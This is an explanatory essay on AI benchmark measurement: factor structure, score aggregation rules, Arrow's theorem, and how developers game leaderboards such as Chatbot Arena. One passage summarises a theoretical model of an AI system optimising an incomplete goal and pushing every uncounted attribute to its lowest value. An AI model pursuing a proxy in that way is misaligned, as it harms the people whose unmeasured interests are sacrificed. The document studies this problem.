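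The number of labels on a benchmark is a poor guide to how many dimensions it measures. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) uses a measure called effective dimensionality, which equals 1 if one component accounts for all the variance and K if K components share it equally. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open-weight models, reported six benchmark scores for 4,576 models, but the effective dimensionality of those scores was only 1.7. For the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, it was 1.1. BigCodeBench has one label, practical coding, but its effective dimensionality was 29 when analysed task by task. However, only eight or nine of its components were larger than chance would produce, and only two or three reappeared reliably when Sha and Zhao split the models into random halves.

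### How the choice of models changes the factors

Pooling models released years apart can create a general factor by itself. Here are six made-up models:

| Model | Year | Coding | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2023 | 25 | 25 |
| C | 2023 | 30 | 20 |
| D | 2026 | 70 | 80 |
| E | 2026 | 75 | 75 |
| F | 2026 | 80 | 70 |

Within each year, models that are better at coding are worse at maths, with a correlation of −1. Across all six models, the correlation is +0.95 and the first component accounts for 97% of the variance. A buyer choosing between the three 2026 models would find that they have the same average and differ only in the trade-off between coding and maths, even though the pooled analysis suggests that one general ability explains nearly everything.

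Real benchmarks show a milder version of this effect. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks that cover long periods. When Krakauer estimated how scores rose with release date and subtracted that trend, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between the five benchmarks stayed positive. In Zhu's data, a similar adjustment lowered the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range for the change ran from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Subtracting the trend also removes real improvement in newer models. Release dates seem to inflate the general factor without fully explaining it.

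Model size may have a similar effect. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in his data, which accounts for 72% of the common variance, mostly stands in for the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between puzzle sets from 0.64 to 0.48. When he included size in the statistical model and also rescaled the scores with a logistic curve, the largest factor's share fell to 41%. But rescaling alone gave the same 41%, so the drop is weak evidence that size was responsible. Zhu tried a similar rescaling on newer models, and the first factor's share rose to 91.8%.

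Which models are sampled can change the sign of a correlation between benchmarks. Among 188 mostly well-known models, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. Across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, it was about +0.5. They attribute the reversal largely to the different mix of model sizes.

The number of dimensions may also vary with model strength. Sha and Zhao sorted the leaderboard by overall score and calculated effective dimensionality for groups of 500 models. It fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. They suggest that the developers of the top models had different priorities in training. Krakauer reports a similar rise over time. The first component's share fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after September 2024,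 but the later figure comes from just four models.

Krakauer also looks for specialised abilities beneath the general factor. After he subtracts the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turn negative and the average is −0.24. The subtraction alone would produce nearly the same average, so it is weak evidence for his interpretation that the general factor hides specialisation. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero, and five such remainders have an average correlation of about −1/4. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. MATH still correlates positively with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and a test of school arithmetic still correlates positively with a coding test. With only 19 models, both groupings are tentative.

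### Abilities that produce no factor

A factor describes a way the models in the sample differ. If every model has a skill to the same degree, or every model lacks it, scores on that skill don't vary and no factor can appear. Krakauer notes that saturated benchmarks become useless for factor analysis for this reason. A spelling test would probably reveal no spelling factor among today's leading models, even though spelling is an ability. Two separate skills that always improve together would appear as one factor.

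The mix of tests also affects how many dimensions appear to matter. Suppose models differ in two unrelated skills. If five perfect tests measure each skill, PCA gives two components with 50% of the variance each. If nine tests measure the first skill and one measures the second, the first component gets 90% for the same models. Real collections of benchmarks lean towards maths and coding. Twelve benchmarks make up 80% of the weight in Epoch's first component, and at least eight of them involve solving maths problems or writing code. A social skill that only one benchmark tested could easily look like noise.

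### Equal scores, different abilities

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures for the Open LLM Leaderboard, using answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models. They preferred one with a general factor and a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks. In this structure, a model's chance of answering a question correctly is:

P(correct) = σ(a₀g + a₁s − b)

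Here g is the model's general ability, s is its ability specific to that benchmark, and b is the difficulty of the question. a₀ and a₁ measure how strongly the question draws on each ability, and σ is the same S-shaped curve that the Epoch index uses. A structure with only the general factor predicted held-out answers slightly less well than this one. A structure that let the specific abilities correlate matched the overall pattern of correlations best but predicted held-out answers much worse, a sign that it had fitted noise.

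Hardy and colleagues conclude that two models can have equal scores on all six benchmarks and still have different abilities. In the simplest case, every question draws equally on general ability (g) and a specific ability (s). If model A has one more unit of general ability than model B and one unit less of each specific ability, both have the same chance of answering each question correctly, so no score could distinguish them. Real questions draw on the two abilities in different proportions, so the models would tend to get different questions right even when their totals match.

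This argument shows that such pairs are possible, but not how common they are. Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models by estimated general ability, after adjusting for other influences such as who submitted them. The new ranking broadly matched the official one, with a correlation of 0.86, but differed at the very top. Only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%, although about 90% stayed in the top tenth.

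### Four axes for models and people

A single scale works much less well when it includes people as well as AI models. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in VPCT and ARC-AGI (a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3) but do little better than guessing on GPQA. Many AI models do well on GPQA and poorly on the puzzles, so no single ranking of ability can account for both sets of results.

Multidimensional item response theory allows for this by giving each test-taker several abilities. As *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) explains, each task then has a list of loadings, which are weights for how much each ability counts:

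P(success) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + aₙθₙ − d)

The θ values are the abilities, the a values are the loadings, and d is the difficulty. The formula is compensatory, because a high value on one ability can make up for a low value on another. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), which reports evidence for two distinct abilities within planning alone, contrasts this formula with a non-compensatory version that multiplies separate chances of success. Suppose a task needs both maths and reading, and a model has a 90% chance of success on the maths and a 20% chance on the reading. Multiplying these gives an 18% chance of success on the task. Adding the two abilities inside the S-curve, with loadings of 1 and a difficulty of 0, gives 69%.

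In late summer 2026, researchers extended the Epoch index to four abilities in this way. They included nine groups of people among the test-takers, from average humans to committees of experts, and named each ability after the benchmarks that depend almost entirely on it.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | probably above average humans, below experts |
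| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP, GPQA, FrontierMath | above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | about level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | below people, but without current test results |

The last axis shows how much the result depends on which models took which tests. The eight benchmarks that define it most clearly have no results for any model released after mid-2024, so people's lead on this axis is only over older models. The scientific axis also needs careful interpretation, because its benchmarks reward broad recall across a whole field, which helps a model more than a human specialist.

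The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-takers and benchmarks, about six per test-taker. With so little data, repeated runs of the program produced two different sets of axes. The researchers first assumed a fixed order among people, in which a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis, and a committee is at least as good as one of its members. The runs still produced different axes. The researchers then also assumed that each new release in a model family probably improves on the one before, by more if more time has passed. With both assumptions, all the runs produced the same axes. Runs of a version with three axes still produced different sets.

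Four axes predicted left-out scores far better than one. The four-axis version was ahead by about 1,000 points, with a standard error of 33, on a measure of how much probability each version assigned to those scores. It was only about 107 points ahead of a four-axis version without the added assumptions, so most of the gain came from having more axes, and the assumptions mainly determined which axes they were. The data give stronger support to the claim that AI models and people differ along several dimensions than to these particular four.

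Even in the final version, four of the ten runs placed the human groups much lower on the agentic axis and somewhat higher on fluid intelligence than the other six did. Those four runs fitted the scores just as well. The best AI models have probably passed average humans on fluid intelligence according to the six majority runs, but not according to the other four. The formula was also chosen partly for convenience. The researchers tried the non-compensatory version, but the program never reached a stable answer.

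### What a general factor can predict

A strong general factor justifies predictions about similar models on similar tests. In Zhu's data, a model's average on eleven benchmarks was enough alone to predict its score on an economic benchmark fairly well. Such predictions are less reliable for unusual tests. The Epoch index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks it combines, but its lowest correlation with any of them is 0.46.

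These analyses don't justify predictions about an ability that no benchmark in the collection measures. Such a prediction might succeed in the "deep" world, but in the "contingent" world its success would depend on whether developers had worked on that ability. Epoch AI suggests testing this with a benchmark of something unusual, using questions the models haven't seen in training. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell what counts as unusual.

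Correlations among AI models also don't justify putting people on the same scale. Highly educated people working outside their own field scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. An AI model with that score would probably be weak and fail at visual puzzles too, but three human volunteers solved almost every puzzle in VPCT.

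## What is lost when several scores are combined into one

When scores on different tests are strongly correlated, the method of combining them matters little, because much the same models come out ahead either way. It matters more when the leading models have different strengths. Here are three made-up models with percentage scores on two tests:

| Model | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 |
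| B | 70 | 78 |
| C | 74 | 74 |

No model beats another on both tests, so any overall ranking depends on how someone combines the scores.

### Weights and compensation

With equal weights, A averages 75 and the other two average 74, so A comes first. If coding has a weight of w and science has the remaining 1 − w, the totals are:

- A: 90w + 60(1 − w) = 60 + 30w
- B: 70w + 78(1 − w) = 78 − 8w
- C: 74w + 74(1 − w) = 74

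A and B tie when w, the weight on coding, is 18/38, or about 47.4%. B comes first at any lower weight and A at any higher one, so moving the weight from 50% to 47% changes the winner. Someone who wants a model without a weak area might well choose C, but C doesn't come first at any weight, because A and B both score 74.2 at the tie and one of them scores higher at every other weight.

A weighted average is compensatory. The weights, as in the Artificial Analysis index, determine how many points on one test make up for a point lost on another, and this number stays the same however low the science score falls. With a weight of 0.8 on coding, a model with 100 in coding and zero in science would score 80 and beat C.

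Other rules allow less compensation:

| Rule | A | B | C | What makes up for a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 75.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 | an equal number of points elsewhere |
| Geometric mean | 73.5 | 73.9 | 74.0 | an equal ratio elsewhere (doubling offsets halving) |
| Harmonic mean | 72.0 | 73.8 | 74.0 | only a larger ratio elsewhere |
| Minimum | 60 | 70 | 74 | nothing |

Suppose model A scores 90 in coding and 60 in science. The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product, so A's combined score is √(90 × 60) ≈ 73.5. One more point in science would raise this about as much as 1.5 more points in coding, because a point is a larger fraction of 60 than of 90. If the combined score is instead the lower of the two, A gets 60, and raising its coding score to 100 would not change that.

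All four rules belong to one family, the power means:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The s values are the scores, and the exponent p sets how much the rule lets high scores compensate for low ones. p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p goes to negative infinity. In the example, C overtakes A when p drops below about one third, so the choice of p can decide the winner, just as the choice of weights can.

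### A measure that penalises uneven profiles

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applies power means to a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that averages a model's scores in ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and vision. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate competence in every essential domain, because weakness in one can hold back the rest. The measure averages the power mean over all exponents from −1 to 1 instead of using a single exponent.

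| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

Both models score zero for storing long-term memories, and a single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero too. To prevent this, Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which could represent the smallest competence a test can detect. The data don't determine how small this number should be, but GPT-5's geometric mean would fall from 16 to 8 if it were a thousand times smaller.

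A zero in any domain also limits the final score to at most about half the model's ordinary average, because the model gets almost nothing from the half of the range below p = 0. A model with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would score a little under 40. That score is fair only if the missing ability holds back the other nine, but a model that stores no long-term memories may still write excellent software.

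As outside support, Fourati notes that GPT-5's scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (10% and 18% for two versions of the model) are closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak evidence, since scores on an easier set of puzzles would have matched a higher number.

Fourati also applied the measure to 17 benchmarks and four models from 2025. Gemini 3 Pro led with 67, not far below its arithmetic mean of 72. On the same benchmarks, GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 against 56.5) but a lower geometric mean (39.7 against 42.3). The main cause is a test of understanding computer screens, on which GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%. The geometric mean reflects this serious weakness, which the arithmetic mean mostly hides, but it also magnifies small differences near zero. Claude's lead of 1.6% to 1.0% on a set of hard contest problems affects the geometric mean more than GPT-5.1's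 lead of 61.6% to 47.1% on long texts.

The result also depends on the level at which someone applies the rule. GPT-5's reasoning score of 70 is itself an average of scores for several skills, and their weighted geometric mean is 19. Fourati accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence and recommends publishing the ordinary average alongside the stricter measure. Readers could then tell from a large gap between the two that a profile is uneven, but not which skills are weak.

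### Units, trade-offs and the claim being made

In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) separates three questions that an evaluator should answer before treating a total score as evidence of general capability. Do the individual scores share a unit? Are the trade-offs between them acceptable? Does the total support the claim someone wants to make?

Two scores can both be percentages and still not share a unit. Suppose the makers of the science test replace 20 questions that all three models fail with 20 easy ones that all three answer correctly. A, B and C now score 80, 98 and 94 in science. The gaps between the models are the same, and the arithmetic mean still puts A first. But the geometric mean and the minimum, which used to put C first, now put A first too. A no longer appears to have a particular weak side, although none of the models has changed. Rules that limit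 compensation depend heavily on a common unit, because they compare a coding score with a science score to find the weaker one.

In an average, a test on which models score between 20% and 80% affects the ranking far more than one on which they score between 88% and 90%, even when both tests have the same weight.

To show when a trade-off is unacceptable, Reynolds imagines an employment-law group in Ontario that wants an AI system to draft research memos for lawyers to review. The group would use it for two kinds of request, about whether a termination clause is enforceable and about how much notice of dismissal is reasonable. For each kind, it sets two conditions in advance. The share of reviewed memos with a serious defect must be below 3%, with a margin for statistical uncertainty, and no reviewed memo may contain a citation that can't be traced to a source, however good the rest of the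 work is.

In the invented results, the termination memos pass because 1 of 200 has a serious defect and none has an untraceable citation. The notice memos fail, with serious defects in 18 of 200 and two untraceable citations remaining. Pooling the two gives a defect rate of 4.75%, which would rule out the termination memos even though they pass on their own. If nine in ten requests concerned termination clauses, the pooled rate would be 1.35%, which would hide the failure of the notice memos.

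The third question is whether a result extends to cases beyond those tested, which Reynolds calls projectibility. If the model inside the system scored high on a legal-reasoning benchmark that supplies the relevant documents with each question, that score wouldn't show whether the system can find current law by itself. Vendors made a similar unsupported inference when, as Reynolds recounts, they advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucinations (false or invented answers) because the tools drew on trusted databases. Independent researchers later found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

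A total can fail the first of these tests and still be useful because, as Reynolds points out, a score may predict a specific outcome without measuring any single ability. For example, the Epoch index predicts time horizons fairly well, whether or not its points measure equal amounts of capability.

A total can barely move even when scores on individual questions change a lot. Reynolds cites an experiment in which researchers compared benchmark scores before and after adding irrelevant text to the questions. Over 32 comparisons, the median change in the total was 0.7 percentage points, but the median of the average change per question was 6.8 points. Gains on some questions had cancelled losses on others, so someone whose work resembled the questions with losses would have learned little from the total.

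### Combining rankings instead of scores

Using only the order of the models on each test avoids the problem of units. Social choice theory, the study of how groups reach decisions, offers rules for combining these orders if the tests are treated as voters and the models as candidates.

Under majority voting, one model beats another if it does better on more of the tests. With only the coding and science tests, A, B and C all tie, because the two tests rank them in opposite orders. Any third test would break all three ties and so determine the whole ranking by itself.

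With three tests, majority votes can also form a cycle. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found one in the results of three older models on formal-logic questions. The models' order on accuracy, speed and brevity of answers was:

| Place | Accuracy | Speed | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| 2 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

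GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Whichever model someone ranks first, another beats it on two of the three measures. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. Their data came from HELM, an evaluation suite that records several measures for each test. They searched through combinations of measures to find the cycles, so the result doesn't mean that nine in ten comparisons produce one.

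Many leaderboards use the mean win rate instead. This is the share of tests on which a model beats each rival, averaged over the rivals. It gives every model a number, so it can't produce a cycle, but the order of two models can depend on which others take part. Suppose X beats Y on three tests out of five. X has a win rate of 0.6 and Y has 0.4. Then a third model, Z, joins:

| Place | Tests 1 to 3 | Tests 4 and 5 |
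|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y |
| 2 | Y | Z |
| 3 | Z | X |

X beats both Y and Z on three of the five tests, so its mean win rate stays at (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6. Y beats X on two tests and Z on all five, so its mean win rate is (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7. Y overtakes X, although their test scores have not changed.

Adding a model to a combined ranking can change the order of the others, and this has happened with real models. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on world history by their average place in accuracy, speed and brevity. When there are no ties, this method gives the same order as the mean win rate. Claude 3 Opus came third. When they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind two models it had ranked above. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

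### Arrow's theorem for benchmarks

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can avoid every problem of this kind. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply his theorem to AI benchmarks. With three or more models and several tests, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

| Condition | Meaning for a benchmark |
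|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every possible combination of rankings on the tests. |
| Social ordering | The result is a complete ranking without cycles. |
| Pareto condition | If one model beats another on every test, it ranks higher overall. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The overall order of two models depends only on their order on each test, not on other models. |
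| Non-dictatorship | No single test always determines the overall order. |

Majority voting fails the social-ordering condition, and the mean win rate fails independence. Ranking the models by one test and ignoring the rest meets every condition except non-dictatorship.

The theorem means that every rule fails for some possible results, but a rule may still work well for the results at hand. It also doesn't apply to averages of scores, which use the size of the gaps between models as well as the models' order. Averaging has a different difficulty, though, because the scores need a common unit.

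### Diverse tests make unstable rankings

Zhang and Hardt also measured how easily the rankings of existing benchmarks change. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they calculated how the rankings would change if some of the answers in each test's answer key became random. This shrinks the gaps between models on a test without changing their order, which has the same effect as giving the test less weight. In the example of A and B, A leads by 20 points in coding and B by 18 in science. Randomising slightly more than 10% of the coding answers would cut A's lead there below 18 points and put B first overall.

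They searched for the mixture of noise that would most change each benchmark's ranking of models, and compared the result with the benchmark's diversity, which is 0 if all the tests put the models in the same order and 1 if the orders are unrelated. The noise reversed 12% of the pairs of models on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests with a diversity of 0.13, and 54% on the Open LLM Leaderboard as it stood then, which had a diversity of 0.82. Across the benchmarks and some artificial ones added for comparison, diversity and the share of reversed pairs had a correlation of 0.96.

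For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt kept the top fifth of the models and looked for weaker models that, when added, would most change the order of the top ones. On more than half of these benchmarks, the additions could move some model by at least half the length of the ranking. The correlation with diversity was lower, at 0.61.

These are worst cases. The noise could erase up to 99% of a test's answers, which nearly removes the test. When Zhang and Hardt required at least half of the answers to remain, so that no test could count more than twice as much as another, the share of reversed pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell from 54% to 13%. But some model could still move 45% of the length of the ranking. Reasonable disagreements about weights may therefore leave most of a leaderboard's order unchanged but still greatly change a particular model's rank.

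It is hard to get a stable total from tests that add information, because tests add more information when they rank the models differently, and the total then depends more on the weights. Tests that all rank the models alike give a stable total but add little to what one test would show.

### When majority voting works

*Beyond Arrow* tries to avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem by dropping the condition of universal domain, which requires a rule to handle every conceivable combination of rankings. A rule for a benchmark only has to handle the combinations that occur.

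The main condition that Gordienko and colleagues examine is single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be placed along a line so that, on each test, models do worse the further they are from the best one on either side. The coding and science tests meet this condition with the models in the order A, C, B, because that is their ranking in coding and the reverse of their ranking in science. With three models, the condition only requires that the middle one never comes last. If a third test ranks them C, A, B, the majority ranking is also C, A, B. When the rankings are single-peaked and the number of tests is odd, majority voting produces no cycles and meets all of Arrow's other conditions.

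Two more conditions prevent cycles. One is near-consensus, in which the rankings from any two tests differ on at most one pair of models. The other is group separability, in which every set of three or more models contains a group that ranks either entirely above or entirely below the rest on each test.

Gordienko and colleagues checked these conditions on the HELM data, using 3,486 combinations of models and measures. Single-peakedness held in all 57 subjects for 40.9% of the combinations, and at least one of the three conditions held in all 57 for 46.5%. In individual subjects, majority voting gave a ranking without cycles 93.65% of the time, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

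These figures make the problem look easier than it often is, because four of the six measures were slightly different ways of counting correct answers. The results for sets of three measures show the difference:

| Measures | Single-peaked | Majority ranking without cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98% | 100.00% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

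In the middle row, two nearly identical accuracy measures can outvote the efficiency measure almost every time, so the ranking is consistent mainly because efficiency has little effect on it. With three measures, the share of single-peaked results also fell with more models, from 93% for sets of three to 23% for a set of nine.

In a second collection, OpenML, only four of the 80 datasets met one of the conditions, but 40 still gave a majority ranking without cycles. In another 21, one model beat every other, although there was a cycle among the rest. When no model beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest group in which every model beats all those outside it. This produced a shortlist for 18 of the remaining 19 datasets. A buyer then has to choose from the shortlist according to what the model is for.

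The mean win rate is, however, harder for developers to manipulate than majority voting. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tests a developer would have to include in a model's training data to rank it first. They assumed that training on a test makes the model the best at it and doesn't affect its results on other tests. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tests and 4,507 models, the median model needed 22 tests under the mean win rate, 13 under the arithmetic mean and 12 under majority voting. A likely reason is that a near-perfect score on one test can raise the arithmetic mean a lot, whereas the mean win rate counts only how many models that score beats.

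## How a single score is gamed through what it leaves out

Adding benchmark questions to a model's training data is a direct way to raise its score without making it more capable. A developer can also game a score without breaking any rule, by moving effort from what the score leaves out to what it counts. The argument that this will happen has four premises:

1. The score counts some qualities of a model and leaves out others that matter.
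2. The developer has limited staff, computing power and time.
3. Customers, investors and the press reward the developer for a high score.
4. Work on the counted qualities does little for the others.

If all four hold, effort moves towards the counted qualities, and the score rises by more than the model's real value does.

Suppose a developer can divide ten units of effort between a measured quality, such as passing coding tests, and an unmeasured one, such as writing code that people can maintain. Each unit adds one point to one of the two, and the model's value to its users is:

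value = √(measured × unmeasured)

| Measured (the score) | Unmeasured | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.9 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0 |

Moving from 5 and 5 to 9 and 1 raises the score by 80% and cuts the value by 40%. The first step, to 6 and 4, raises the score by 20% and cuts the value by only 2%, so most of the loss comes from the later steps.

### Paying for one task out of two

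Economists have studied this problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to teach the basic skills on the test. The paper also mentions a South Carolina teacher who gave her classes answers to questions from the statewide test to improve her own performance rating, which is close to training a model on a benchmark.

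In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total effort. The employer can measure the results of only one task and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for those results. Effort on the other task earns nothing extra, so if there is any bonus at all, the worker puts all their effort into the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. The proof assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks.

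The result changes if the two tasks affect each other's cost differently. In a more general version of the model, the best bonus is positive only if this quantity is positive:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₂₂ is how quickly extra effort on the unmeasured task becomes harder, and C₁₂ is how much effort on one task makes extra effort on the other harder. The bonus should be smaller when the tasks compete for attention, which makes C₁₂ positive, and larger when work on one makes the other easier, which makes C₁₂ negative. Whether rewarding benchmark scores does harm therefore depends largely on whether the work that raises them competes with a developer's other work or helps it.

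Some field evidence fits the model. Electronics firms sold their products through their own employees in some districts and through independent sales representatives in others. The best predictor of which they used was the difficulty of measuring each person's sales, and firms tended to use employees where this was hard.

The diagnosis applies to AI better than the remedy does, because an employer can stop paying a bonus, but no single body controls how much attention customers and investors give a leaderboard.

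### Optimising for part of what matters

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model how bad the outcome can get when an AI system pursues an incomplete goal. The mathematics also fits a developer who pursues an incomplete score. People care about L attributes of the world, but the system's goal includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but all of them use up a shared resource, so once it is fully used, one attribute can rise only if another falls.

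Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles at some final state, every attribute missing from the goal ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the system could lower a missing attribute a little, use the freed resource to raise a counted one, and do better on its goal.

This final state need not be terrible, because the lowest possible value of an attribute may be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which people are certain to end up worse off than any level one cares to name. Two are essential:

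- Going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each attribute matters less and less the more of it there is.
- At least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious harm.

The theorem also assumes that the goal stays fixed and that the system pursues it to the end.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four values can add up to at most 100, so their total is highest, at 20, when each is 5. If the service maximises only revenue and engagement quality, and no value can go below zero, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero. The combined value of revenue and engagement quality is then 41% higher,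 but the total of all four is 29% lower, at 14.1.

Neither theorem shows how quickly the damage occurs, and AI developers rarely pursue one score to its limit. How far they go is an empirical question, and the evidence differs across three ways of exploiting an incomplete score.

### Buying score with something uncounted

A developer can raise a score with extra money, retries or preparation if the score doesn't account for them. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. Its score will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points. A developer who runs the test ten times and publishes the best result can expect to report about 58% instead of 50%, at ten times the cost. The choice of harness can have a much larger effect, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show.

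Testing private variants, which are unreleased versions of a model, works like doing extra runs. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons and found that some companies tested many private variants on the Arena before choosing one to publish. Between January and March 2025, they counted ten variants from Google and 27 from Meta, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. Meta's total was 43 when they included the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. They found none from academic laboratories.

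Singh and colleagues also tested how much entering a model more than once might raise its best rating. They entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. These received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

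LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes much of this. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it says its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and lets any developer enter as many variants as capacity permits. It adds that it helped Cohere, where several of the paper's authors work, test nine unreleased models, more than it tested for OpenAI or xAI. Both sides have an interest here, because Cohere's models compete on LMArena's leaderboard.

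The leaderboard's critics and defenders disagree most about how much testing several variants and keeping the best raises a score. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one part of the paper and about 50 points from twenty in another. These can't both be right, since more variants should produce a larger gain. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note defending the leaderboard, attributes the result to the amount of variation the simulation assumed. In LMArena's own simulation, the best of 50 identical entries gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and this gain shrinks as new votes arrive.

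A rough calculation supports LMArena on this point. After 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest rating among 50 identical entries should therefore be about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high. Chance could also easily explain the 17-point gap between Cohere's identical copies, because each rating had a margin of error of roughly 20 points.

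However, companies don't normally test identical copies. When variants differ, the highest-rated one is probably the one voters like best, and its advantage doesn't fade as votes accumulate. LMArena considers this a benefit, because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That defence is sound if the rating is presented only as a measure of what Arena voters prefer. But choosing among variants by Arena rating can sacrifice other qualities for voters' approval, and readers who take the rating as a measure of general capability can't see this because the other variants' scores stay private.

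LMArena first replied that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison similarly objected that a company can still test dozens of variants and release the one with the highest score. Singh and colleagues propose limiting private variants, perhaps to three at a time, and publishing every result. LMArena has instead promised that if a developer tests more than ten variants in parallel, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has received 2,000 new votes. The new votes would correct a score that was high by luck, but wouldn't reveal trade-offs that the score leaves out.

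Private testing also gives a developer data. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of user prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Old prompts help a developer prepare for new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

### Neglecting what the score doesn't count

Singh and colleagues ran an experiment close to the ten-unit example. They trained three copies of a small model for the same number of steps and varied only the share of the training data that came from Chatbot Arena. The rest was a general mixture including maths, code and several languages. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, and on MMLU.

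| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell by only 0.6 points at the highest share of Arena data. This is good evidence that narrow training can raise a score without making a model better in general. It is weaker evidence that other abilities suffer, because the drop was so small. MMLU is also a limited test of what the model might have lost, since much of the data that the Arena prompts replaced was for following instructions, writing code and using other languages. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts, so the gain may not carry over to human votes.

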